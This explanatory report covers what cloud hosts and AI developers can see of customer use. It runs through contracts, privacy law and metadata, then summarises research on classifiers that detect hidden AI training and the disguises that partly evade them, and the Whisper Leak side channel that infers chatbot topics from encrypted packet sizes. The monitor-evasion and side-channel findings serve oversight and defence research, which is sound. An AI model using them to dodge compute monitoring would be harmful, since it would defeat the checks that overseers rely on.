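# What cloud and AI providers can observe about how customers use their services

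## Who handles a customer's data when it uses a cloud or AI service?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. A hospital or ministry that uses it keeps its files and runs its programs on machines owned by a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and pays for what it uses. Companies sell artificial intelligence in much the same way. The customer sends a question, document or recording to a model on somebody else's computers and gets an answer back. The sellers' rules forbid customers from using these services to break into computer systems or spy on people, for example. A seller can enforce such a rule only if it learns that a customer has broken it, and what it can learn depends largely on who runs the machines and who runs the model.

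### The parties and the rules

The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account and accepts the terms. Its end users are the staff or members of the public who use what the customer has built. The cloud host owns and runs the computers, and the model developer trained the AI model. The customer may buy through a reseller, which sells another company's service, or an integrator, which combines services from several companies into a finished system.

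One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI develops the GPT models and also sells direct access to them. Microsoft rents out machines in its cloud, Azure, and sells other companies' models there. A customer can also be the host if it installs the software on its own servers.

A provider's policies can cover people who have no account with it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, covers customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products built on Claude. Google Cloud likewise counts resellers, distributors and their customers among its own "customers" in a privacy notice. A customer may also have to follow two sets of rules. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) says that each developer whose models it sells has its own policy, which applies alongside the AWS one. But a provider may not know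 everyone its policies cover. If an integrator holds the account, the bill is in the integrator's name, and the host may not know whose system it is running.

The example from here on is an agency that wants to search the recordings of phone calls it holds. A speech model turns each recording into text. A language model or a search program then finds the calls in which someone mentions a certain name or place, and an analyst reads the results and decides what to do. The agency is the customer and its analysts are the end users. The people on the calls are neither, and they have no dealings with the provider.

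A use restriction is a rule in a contract or published policy that forbids certain uses of a service. Anthropic forbids customers to target or "track a person or their property without that person's consent" by monitoring, among other things, their communications. The clause also covers analysis of previously collected data, such as an archive of old recordings. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services similarly bars ongoing surveillance and persistent tracking without valid consent.

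Rules like these depend on consent and purpose, which are hard to determine from a recording. A bank that transcribes helpline calls with the callers' agreement may use the same model on the same sort of audio. Anthropic exempts tracking that people have agreed to. It also reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, so if the agency is a public body, outsiders who read the published policy may not know which rules it has to follow.

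### Content and metadata

Providers divide what they hold about a customer into customer content and metadata. Content is what the customer puts in or gets out. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define it to include text, audio and any results computed from them, so it covers both the agency's recordings and its transcripts. Metadata records which account used which service, when, how much and at what cost. Google Cloud calls the two categories "Customer Data" and "Service Data", while OpenAI calls account details, usage statistics and billing information "system data". The label matters in practice because a customer can have OpenAI store its content in a chosen region, but that choice does not cover system data.

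*Usage reporting*, a guide from the speech-recognition software company Speechmatics, includes a sample metadata record. The record has fields for the customer, the contract, the licence and the time of the job, and it describes the audio as a two-channel WAV file, two seconds long, with the language set to English. It doesn't reveal who spoke or what they said, but a year of such records would show how many hours of audio the agency transcribes, in which languages and at what times of day.

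Content and metadata are hard to separate, partly because customers type content into places that providers treat as metadata. AWS's *Data protection* guide warns customers against putting sensitive information into tags and name fields, since these may end up in billing or diagnostic logs. Deepgram, another speech-recognition company, lets customers supply key terms for the software to listen for, and offers a setting that blanks out those terms before they enter the usage records. Without that setting, an agency that supplied a list of surnames could send the list to the vendor along with its monthly hours.

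Providers also create metadata from content. Many run classifiers, programs that label content or behaviour as suspect or not, and OpenAI counts these labels as metadata derived from customer content. A label can still reveal something about a conversation after the conversation has been deleted.

### Running a service and reading what passes through it

A managed model is one that a provider runs and the customer reaches over a network. When the customer sends it a recording, the audio travels encrypted, and the provider's machines ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can transcribe it and return the text. The call is therefore readable, for a short time at least, on computers that the agency does not control.

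Microsoft's computers could process the agency's calls for years without any employee reading one. Microsoft describes how it checks for abuse of the models it runs itself, including OpenAI's. Programs look for signs of abuse, and if they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. Other AI models do this review by default. Human reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access.

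So when a company tells the public that it does not see its customers' data, it may mean any of three things.

A model's developer may be unable to see a customer's data. AWS runs other companies' models in its Bedrock service by copying each developer's software into accounts that only the AWS Bedrock team controls. According to AWS, the developers have no access to those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or responses. Anthropic therefore could not read the agency's Bedrock traffic.

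The provider may mean that it *has promised not to look*. AWS prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely, and designs its systems to prevent such access, unless the customer requests it, the law requires it, or AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse. A suspected breach of the rules may well fall within these exceptions.

The provider may also mean that it does not look at the data, though little prevents it from doing so. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring (checking for breaches of its rules) across most of its services, but lists no such retention for audio transcription. That is a choice about storage, and it leaves open whether a program checks the audio during processing.

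Not looking at customer data, promising not to look and being unable to see it differ most in how the company can begin to get the information. A company that does not look can start as soon as it has a reason, as Microsoft did with its own records of the Israeli military's use of Azure. A company that has promised not to look needs an exception to that promise or new terms. A company that cannot see the data has to rebuild the service or ask the customer.

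### The phone calls, run in five ways

Suppose first that the agency buys managed models directly from OpenAI. OpenAI has the account details, the bill and the amount of use. It keeps no abuse-monitoring log of the recordings sent to its transcription service. To make the transcripts searchable, the agency may then convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that let a program find passages with similar meanings, or give them to a language model with a question. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for both of these services for up to 30 days, and the logs may contain prompts and responses. Words from a phone call can therefore end up in OpenAI's logs at this stage, even though it did not retain them during transcription. An agency with approval for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing, avoids most of this, but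 OpenAI then makes the agency responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules.

The agency could instead buy the same model through another company's cloud, in which case who handles its data depends on the seller. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS retains all traffic for a limited time and may have its own staff review it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. AWS's *Data retention* guide states that customers who have not agreed to this cannot use those models, and that AWS passes none of the content on to Anthropic. AWS, rather than Anthropic, can therefore check whether the agency follows Anthropic's use restriction. Microsoft also does not share prompts with the developers of the models it runs, but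 it may give them the customer's contact details and usage volume, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

On Azure, by contrast, Anthropic operates Claude, although customers buy it through Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, and pay on their Azure bill. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also names Anthropic as the data processor, the term in privacy law for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. When the model runs on Azure machines, retained prompts and responses stay there, including anything flagged for Anthropic to review. Classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems, according to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through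 Foundry because of this arrangement. This is one anonymous remark, but it is consistent with the fact that a different company would handle the bank's prompts if the bank bought the same model from a different cloud.

With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the agency no longer needs a company to run the model for it. It rents machines with suitable chips and runs a speech model and a language model on them itself. The host knows which machines the agency rents and for how long, but cannot tell from this whether the agency is processing intercepted calls or film subtitles. The calls are still in the memory of the host's computers. Unless the agency adds confidential computing, hardware protection that hides data from the host during processing, it has to rely on promises like AWS's that the host will not see them. The model's developer only published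 the files, so it may not know that the agency exists, and it would learn more only if the software sent data out. To reduce that risk, Microsoft scans the containers (ready-to-run software packages) of the models it sells itself for flaws that could leak data, but it does not scan every model in its catalogue.

The agency could instead buy speech software and install it on its own servers. No outside company then hosts the data, and the developer receives only what the software reports. Speechmatics collects the customer's name, the duration of the audio and technical details such as the file format, but never the audio or the transcripts. The software sends these reports by default, but Speechmatics' *Automatic usage reporting* guide explains how to turn them off. Speechmatics asks customers with offline installations to send in their usage figures themselves by the last working day of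 each month. The connected version of Microsoft's speech software, by contrast, stops working if the customer's network blocks the billing data.

The last option is an air-gapped installation, which is cut off from outside networks, including the vendor's. Microsoft sells a version of its speech-to-text software for this purpose, but only to customers it has approved. The agency would fill in a form about itself and its intended use, wait up to ten business days for a decision, and pay for a year's commitment in advance. The software would then write its usage records to the agency's own disk. Microsoft would know less about how this system runs than about any other it sells for the job, though it would still know the agency's stated purpose from the form.

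The table shows what each company can see in each of the five arrangements. "Identity" means the account holder's identity. If an integrator buys the service, the integrator is the account holder.

| Arrangement | Company | Identity | Spending | Volume | Content (calls, prompts) | Outputs (transcripts, answers) | What the agency does with the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model from its developer | Developer, which also runs the service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, during processing; logs for some services | Same as content | |
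| Same model through another company's cloud | Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the host runs the model | Same as content | |
| | Developer | On some clouds | On some clouds | On some clouds | Only where the developer runs the model | Same as content | |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Host | Yes | Yes | Machine time, not number of calls | Within technical reach, but barred to staff with exceptions | Same as content | |
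| | Developer | No | No | No | No | No | |
| Software on the agency's own servers | Developer (the agency is the host) | Yes | Yes | Hours of audio, unless reporting is off | No | No | |
| Air-gapped installation | Developer (the agency is the host) | Yes | Yes, in advance | Amount bought, not amount used | No | No | Only the purpose given on the form |

The last column covers what a rule against tracking people is mostly about, and it is empty in nearly every row. An analyst who finds a name in a transcript may close the file or put the caller on a watch list. Either way, this happens in the agency's own systems, after the provider's part is over. The provider of a managed model might see some of it if the agency also used the model for the next step, such as drafting a report on the caller. Otherwise, the provider has to ask the agency. When AWS's checks turn up a possible breach on Bedrock,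 AWS may write to the account's email address to request information about the customer's use, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply.

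## What do contracts and privacy law let a provider look at?

AWS can ask such questions because its Service Terms (AWS, 2026) require customers to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check compliance. A host that declines to open a customer's files without asking usually cites privacy, by which it may mean either a statute or a promise in its own contract. The difference matters because the host can change its contract, at least for new customers, but not the statute.

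### What the standard contracts allow

Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud all define customer content broadly. Microsoft's Products and Services Data Protection Addendum (2025), its contract on handling customers' data, includes all text, sound, video, images and software that a customer provides through an online service. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general terms for its cloud products, adds whatever its AI services return. The AWS Customer Agreement (2026) excludes account information from its definition, and the AWS Service Terms also exclude tags and resource identifiers. If the agency tags a batch of recordings with a suspect's name, AWS's promises about content do not cover the tag. Google Cloud's definition covers what customers and their users put in and what they derive from it.

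The Microsoft definition comes from the April 2025 edition of the addendum. Microsoft (2026) has since reissued the addendum, most recently in November 2026. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), the May 2026 edition gave customers less notice of new AI subcontractors but kept the procedure for legal demands and the bans on profiling and advertising.

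AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft may process content to deliver the service, prevent and repair faults, and improve security, but not for user profiling, advertising or market research. For business purposes such as billing and forecasting, it may compile statistics but may not analyse the content itself. Microsoft staff have no standing access to content in its main cloud services, and employees who need access get it for a limited time and with management oversight. Google Cloud's customers instruct the company to process their data to provide, secure and monitor the services.

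None of these purposes plainly includes opening a customer's files to check whether the customer is breaking the rules. A provider could argue that it has to remove abusive customers to "maintain" or "secure" a service, and it would be the first to decide how far that argument applies. AWS seems to accept some version of this argument, since its public description of staff access lists fraud and abuse as exceptions, although the Customer Agreement clause mentions neither.

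The AWS Acceptable Use Policy gives AWS a more explicit right, stating that it "may investigate any suspected violation" (AWS, 2021). The policy does not limit how AWS investigates. But the Customer Agreement prevails if the two conflict, so the right to investigate does not override the agreement's promise about content. The Service Terms prevail over both, and they let AWS apply its automated abuse checks to products with built-in generative AI. AWS therefore has a firmer contractual basis for scanning prompts in those products than for opening stored recordings.

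Microsoft's terms have a similar gap. Its general terms let it run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect breaches of its rules. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) dates this clause to 1 May 2026. The clause describes the checks as "part of providing" the AI services. This wording matters because the data protection addendum, which prevails in a conflict, allows processing to provide a service. Microsoft has no matching clause for ordinary storage. Customers keep the terms that were in force when they bought or last renewed their subscription, so some may not yet have agreed to the classifier clause.

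The rules for storage are also less specific. Microsoft's bans on surveillance and tracking are in its code of conduct for AI services. Its general acceptable use policy and AWS's both bar illegal use and use "to violate the rights of others", but neither mentions surveillance. If the agency only stored its recordings in the cloud, the provider would have to decide whether the agency was breaking a law or violating somebody's rights. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft says its terms forbid uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians, but a customer who read only the general policy would have to infer this.

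The providers have much more freedom to stop a service than to look inside it. AWS may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could create a security risk or expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. If AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the rules, it normally gives the customer two business days to remove that content. Google Cloud's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before Google may suspend the service.

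Microsoft promises reasonable notice before suspending a service, unless it believes it must act at once, and promises to suspend no more of the service than is reasonably necessary. For AI services, it needs only "a reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking the rules. Under these standard terms, a provider could act on a credible newspaper report without opening any of the customer's files. But large customers may negotiate different terms, as Israel did for Project Nimbus, its government cloud contract with Google and Amazon.

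Audit rights mostly favour the customer. Where the relevant standard provides for audits, Microsoft has outside auditors check its security at least once a year and gives customers the reports. If data protection law requires more than these reports provide, the customer can pay for a further audit by an independent firm. The auditors check whether Microsoft protects the agency's recordings, and have no reason to ask what the agency does with them. The nearest equivalent for a provider is AWS's right to request information, which depends on the customer answering truthfully.

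### What happens when an engineer needs access

Some providers let customers watch or control staff access. Microsoft does this through Customer Lockbox, which Azure customers have to switch on. Suppose the agency opens a support ticket because its transcription server has stopped working. A Microsoft engineer first tries to fix it with diagnostic tools and records that Azure itself generates. If that fails, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions through an internal system, and a manager at Microsoft may have to approve the request.

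If the engineer needs to see customer data, for example by logging in to the server, Lockbox sends a request to the agency. The agency's approver reads the reason for the request and accepts or refuses it. An unanswered request expires after four days, and an accepted one usually gives the engineer eight hours of access. The agency can look up the request and the decision in its activity log.

Google's Access Transparency gives a customer a log of Google staff's access to its content, including the time, the resource, the reason and the employee's location. A separate tool, Access Approval, requests the customer's consent beforehand. If the agency used both, a Google engineer working on the same ticket would need approval before doing the repair, and the log would list customer support as the reason for access.

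Microsoft does not ask for consent through Lockbox when it answers a legal demand or handles an emergency such as a major outage. Google also exempts some kinds of access from customer approval. Both companies designed their tools for honest customers with technical problems. The tools work poorly for investigating misuse, because a guilty customer could refuse the request or delete files after receiving it.

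Google's list of reasons for access includes reviews that Google starts itself for security, fraud, abuse or compliance. Its documentation gives the example of checking whether a customer follows the terms of service. Google therefore considers at least some such access compatible with its promises and with the law.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the recordings, the agency is normally the controller and the cloud host is the processor. If the agency is an EU police force, a separate law enforcement directive covers its police work instead of the GDPR and has a similar rule for processors.

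Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's "documented instructions", unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes breaks the regulation, and Article 28 then treats it as the controller for that use. So a European host could not open the agency's recordings just because an employee was curious or suspicious.

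In practice, the provider writes most of the customer's instructions. Microsoft counts its own contract, its product documentation and the customer's settings as the customer's complete instructions. It could add a clause in which the customer instructs it to check for misuse. It could also openly act as a controller when checking for misuse, as it already does when it uses personal data for billing and financial reporting. It would then need its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people on the calls, and would have to meet a controller's duties to inform them.

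Under the GDPR, a company's legitimate interest does not by itself justify processing data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects that get extra protection. A large archive of phone calls will contain all of these, and the host cannot know which calls contain them before it looks. This is a serious legal obstacle to opening recordings, but a much smaller one to checking how much storage the agency rents.

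Article 28 also requires a processor to tell the controller immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law. If Microsoft concluded that the agency was analysing calls unlawfully, it would therefore have to tell the agency.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly restricts disclosure. Section 2702 bars companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing services to the public from knowingly giving the contents of customers' communications to others. Several exceptions let a company disclose contents with consent, when necessary to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It may also give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. The Act lets a company give records without content to private parties but restricts giving them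 to the government.

Section 2701 of the Stored Communications Act makes it an offence to access stored communications without authorisation, but it exempts conduct authorised by the company providing the service. The Act therefore does not stop AWS from assigning its own staff to read a customer's files, though AWS's contract with the customer may.

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts and other intermediaries to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. It does not stop a host from investigating voluntarily, although companies sometimes cite it as if it forbade monitoring. Under Article 7, a host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its exemption from liability for customers' content merely for doing so.

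A host may still have a reason not to look, because investigating can create duties it would not otherwise have had. It keeps its exemption only if it does not know about illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. Article 18 also requires a host to inform the authorities if it finds a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

American law on child sexual abuse material works in much the same way. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. But the section expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search for such material. This also protects prosecutions, because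 if Congress ordered companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed a warrant.

### Law or promise?

So privacy law generally lets a provider investigate misuse, but it restricts some methods, and the provider's own terms restrict others. Suppose a journalist tells the agency's cloud host that analysts are using the recordings to track people without consent. The table shows how the law and the standard terms apply to the steps the host might take.

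| Step | Law | Standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to explain | No bar | AWS requires customers to answer reasonable requests |
| Run a classifier on the agency's prompts | Under the GDPR, needs an instruction or the host's own legal basis | Microsoft allows it for AI services |
| Open stored recordings | Same GDPR test, stricter for sensitive subjects; the Stored Communications Act does not bar the host's own staff | No express permission at AWS or Microsoft |
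| Give recordings to the police voluntarily | Barred in the US, with exceptions such as emergencies | AWS and Microsoft promise to do so only if the law requires it |
| Suspend the account | No general bar | Allowed on reasonable belief or determination |

The contracts are stricter than American law in two of these rows. The Stored Communications Act would let AWS read the recordings and, in an emergency, give them to the police without a court order. The wording of the Customer Agreement makes it doubtful that AWS may read them, and bars AWS from giving them to the police unless it has a legal duty to do so. When Microsoft decided not to open the Israeli military's content during its review, it likewise cited its own principle of respecting customers' privacy and did not cite a law against opening the content.

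Providers have good reasons to make such promises. A hospital would hesitate to store patient records with a company that might browse them whenever someone made an accusation, and it would remain responsible for those records as their controller. Regulators also read these contracts closely. According to PPC Land, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse found seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier data processing agreements, and concluded only in November 2025, after three years of negotiation, that Microsoft 365 could operate within the GDPR. Microsoft would have found it hard to justify to the commissioner a right to search customers' files on suspicion.

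Limiting a provider's access to customers' files also helps keep governments from seeing them. If a provider has a team and a system for searching the files, officials can try to compel it to search on their behalf. Microsoft promises to redirect law enforcement demands to the customer where it can and, if it has to comply, to notify the customer unless the law forbids it. In the US, the contract can also affect legal protection. For a service that only stores or processes data, the Stored Communications Act protects contents only if the provider isn't authorized to access them to provide other services. A contract that gives the provider very broad rights to read customers' files could therefore weaken that protection.

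The complaint against these promises is that they protect the account holder, even when that customer is violating other people's privacy. The people on the agency's calls never agreed to the contract and gain almost nothing from it. AWS's agreement gives no rights to third parties, except those AWS agrees to defend or compensate. If a caller in Europe asked Microsoft whether the agency held a recording of them, Microsoft would redirect the request to the agency. The caller could go to a data protection authority, but would first need reason to suspect that the recording existed. The promises can also make a provider's own rule against surveillance difficult to enforce.

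The case for promising not to scan customers' files routinely is much stronger than the case for promising not to conduct a limited review after credible evidence of abuse. A provider could write an exception into its contract for such reviews, require a senior employee to approve each one, and log what staff opened. For European customers, it would still have to comply with the GDPR. But a rival or a hostile government could make false accusations to get a customer's files opened, and some banks and hospitals would probably buy from a competitor whose contract had no such exception.

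## What can a cloud host learn without reading customer content?

A host that has promised not to open its customers' files still has many other records, which it needs to send bills, keep its machines running and prevent fraud. Its contracts usually give it more freedom to study these records than to study content. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how cloud hosts could help enforce rules on AI, draws on the privacy policies of large and small hosts and interviews with staff at six. Hosts already collect names, payment details, the network addresses from which users connect, the hardware each customer rents and for how long, and the power use and network traffic of that hardware. Some also record how hard each chip is working.

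If the agency that searches phone calls rents from such a host, the host could draw these conclusions from its records:

| Record | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | That the customer is, for example, a police force | Who the final user is, if an integrator holds the account |
| Payment | Who pays, how much, and whether spending has jumped | Why it has jumped |
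| Region | Where the customer keeps its data | Where the people on the calls live |
| Service names | That the customer uses speech-to-text, translation or search | Which programs it runs on plain rented machines |
| Storage volume | How large the archive is and how fast it grows | Whether it holds calls, films or backups |
| Chip type and hours | The most computing the customer can have done | What the chips computed |
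| Network traffic | When data arrives, how much, and from which addresses | What the data contains |
| Power draw | How hard the machines work, and perhaps whether they are training a model | What the model is for |
| Support tickets | Whatever the customer writes about its system, sometimes including its purpose | Anything the customer leaves out |
| Staff hours | How much help the host's engineers gave, and on which project | What the customer did with the finished system |

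According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the identity information but can hardly change the billing records, because the host counts the machine hours itself. Customers can alter their power draw and network traffic by rewriting their programs, though this will probably slow the programs down.

Most of these records reveal little on their own. Suppose the agency's archive grows by a terabyte a day, enough for about 35,000 hours of calls at the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits per second. Storage volume also featured in Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of Azure, but volume alone would not distinguish the agency from a film studio. If the host also knows that the customer is a police force and pays for large amounts of speech-to-text, it has good reason to ask questions, though it still would not know whether a court had authorised the recordings.

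### Stolen accounts and cryptocurrency mining

Hosts already use these records to detect fraud. A thief who obtains a customer's password may rent as many powerful machines as the account allows and use them to mine cryptocurrency, running repetitive calculations to earn digital coins while the customer gets the bill. The host can see signs of this without opening a file. It may notice a login from a new country, machines in a region the customer has never used, and chips that run at full load day and night. It may also see connections to known mining pools, which are groups of miners who share the work.

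Mining also leaves traces in the hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues detected covert mining with the performance counters built into processors. They expected that miners could hide by restricting their activity but would then earn less.

A host can act much more easily on a stolen account than on suspected surveillance. The account's owner wants the host to investigate and can quickly confirm that somebody else started the machines. An agency suspected of surveillance started its own machines and may not want an investigation.

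### How much computing did the customer do?

A host can estimate the number of calculations a customer has run from four quantities:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform at best, and utilisation is the share of that speed it actually reaches. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and uses them at 40% of their peak:

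1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24

The host knows the number of chips and the rental time from its billing records. It can look up the chips' peak speed, but this depends on the precision the customer uses, and many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The host has to measure or assume the utilisation. If it assumes 100%, it gets the most operations the customer could have run on those machines at that precision, which is about 2.6 × 10^24.

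No single training run on those machines can have been larger than this total. It may have been much smaller, since the customer could have trained several models, run existing ones or left some chips idle. A customer could also split one training run across several hosts, so that each host sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend estimating operations per second as well as the total, because a customer that uses one host after another may stay below the limit on total operations at each but still needs an unusually large number of chips at once.

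The estimate is most useful for ruling customers out. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, a customer would need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days to reach that threshold. A host could use its billing records to find customers of that size and ignore everyone else.

But a host can't tell from this estimate what the computing is for. A customer could use 10^24 operations to forecast the weather, train a medical model or transcribe phone calls. Surveillance may also need far less computing. Suppose one chip transcribes speech 100 times faster than people speak. Ten chips could then transcribe 24,000 hours of calls a day. Over a month they would use about a hundredth of the computing in the example above, so a rule that applied only to very large customers would not cover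 the agency.

### Can a host tell training from inference?

Training a model means adjusting its parameters with data, and inference means using the finished model. Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to large training runs, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart from the outside, mostly for use in international agreements. They call this workload classification, where a workload is any computing job.

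Heim and colleagues cited early work in which classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. They warned that researchers had run most of the jobs in such datasets themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that a real cloud would be more varied. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

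Rahman and Tajdari used a wider range of hardware. They ran about 1,400 jobs, including training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and mining, on nine models of Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

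A host where few customers run training jobs would still get many false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari expect a host to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, to protect legitimate customers, but it would then miss more training.

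The method works partly because training requires more computing than inference. Inference runs data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. A customer can spread this energy use over a longer period or mix it with other work, but cannot train the model without it.

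Rahman and Tajdari also tested customers who hide what they are doing. Over five rounds, they devised 20 kinds of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. They then tested it on each kind without first showing it examples of that kind. It detected almost all disguised training that ran on several chips at once, which is how developers train large models. It did worst when the customer knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, detecting 43–87% of that training.

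These results assume that the customer cannot tamper with the readings. That is reasonable when the customer runs programs on a machine that the host manages, but less so when the customer rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system. If a regulator wants to check the owner of the machines, the owner could report false readings. Other researchers have therefore measured electricity from outside the chip.

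In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. To test each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Detection improved when they added a rule that looked for a brief drop in power when the model updates its parameters. They used only one chip, so the accuracy may be lower on other hardware.

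A host can look for AI training with a power meter for a whole building, which is easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of runs that used it. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

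But Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data and have not yet tested the method on a real data centre. Their program detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it.

A host could also ask customers to declare their work and look for activity that doesn't match. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program only on recordings of the electric current GPUs drew during permitted work, so it needed no examples of forbidden training or disguises. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of forbidden training, including training hidden with five disguises, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a host monitoring 1,000 chips separately would get more than 100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on honest and complete recordings of the permitted work.

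Network traffic and chip counts are weaker signals of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that training and inference can both divide a model among the chips in one server, so the traffic between those chips may look similar. It rates the number of chips in a job as a poor indicator where one operator controls a whole site, because the operator can split a large job into several that look harmless.

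This research is useful for enforcing a limit on training, but most of the agency's work is inference, as is making subtitles for a film. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a system called WAVE can distinguish types of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but measuring the programs makes them run more than ten times slower. Even if a host could tell that a customer was running a speech model, it wouldn't know whose speech the model was processing.

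### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encrypted network traffic can still reveal something about the subject of a conversation. Chatbots usually send each token, a word or part of a word, as soon as the model produces it. Common forms of encryption hide the text but add only a fixed amount to its length, so a longer token produces a larger packet. An observer can record the sizes of the packets and the time between them without reading them.

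*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 language models from a range of companies. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations using packet sizes and timing.

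Each classifier's score reflects how well it found the target conversations and avoided false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms. This projection is much less certain than the scores, as they partly acknowledge. They had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. At the latter rate, an observer who found a fifth of the target conversations would get about five false alarms for every conversation correctly identified.

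The experiment also covered only one topic, with one question per conversation. The greater variety of real traffic would make the attack harder, but longer conversations could give an observer more data.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not respond. All the main results date from before these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, which disguises the size of the tokens.

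In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the added text lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, probably because the timing and total size still revealed some information. McDonald and Bar Or still thought the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. In simulations, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. Adding dummy packets also helped, but doubled or tripled the traffic.

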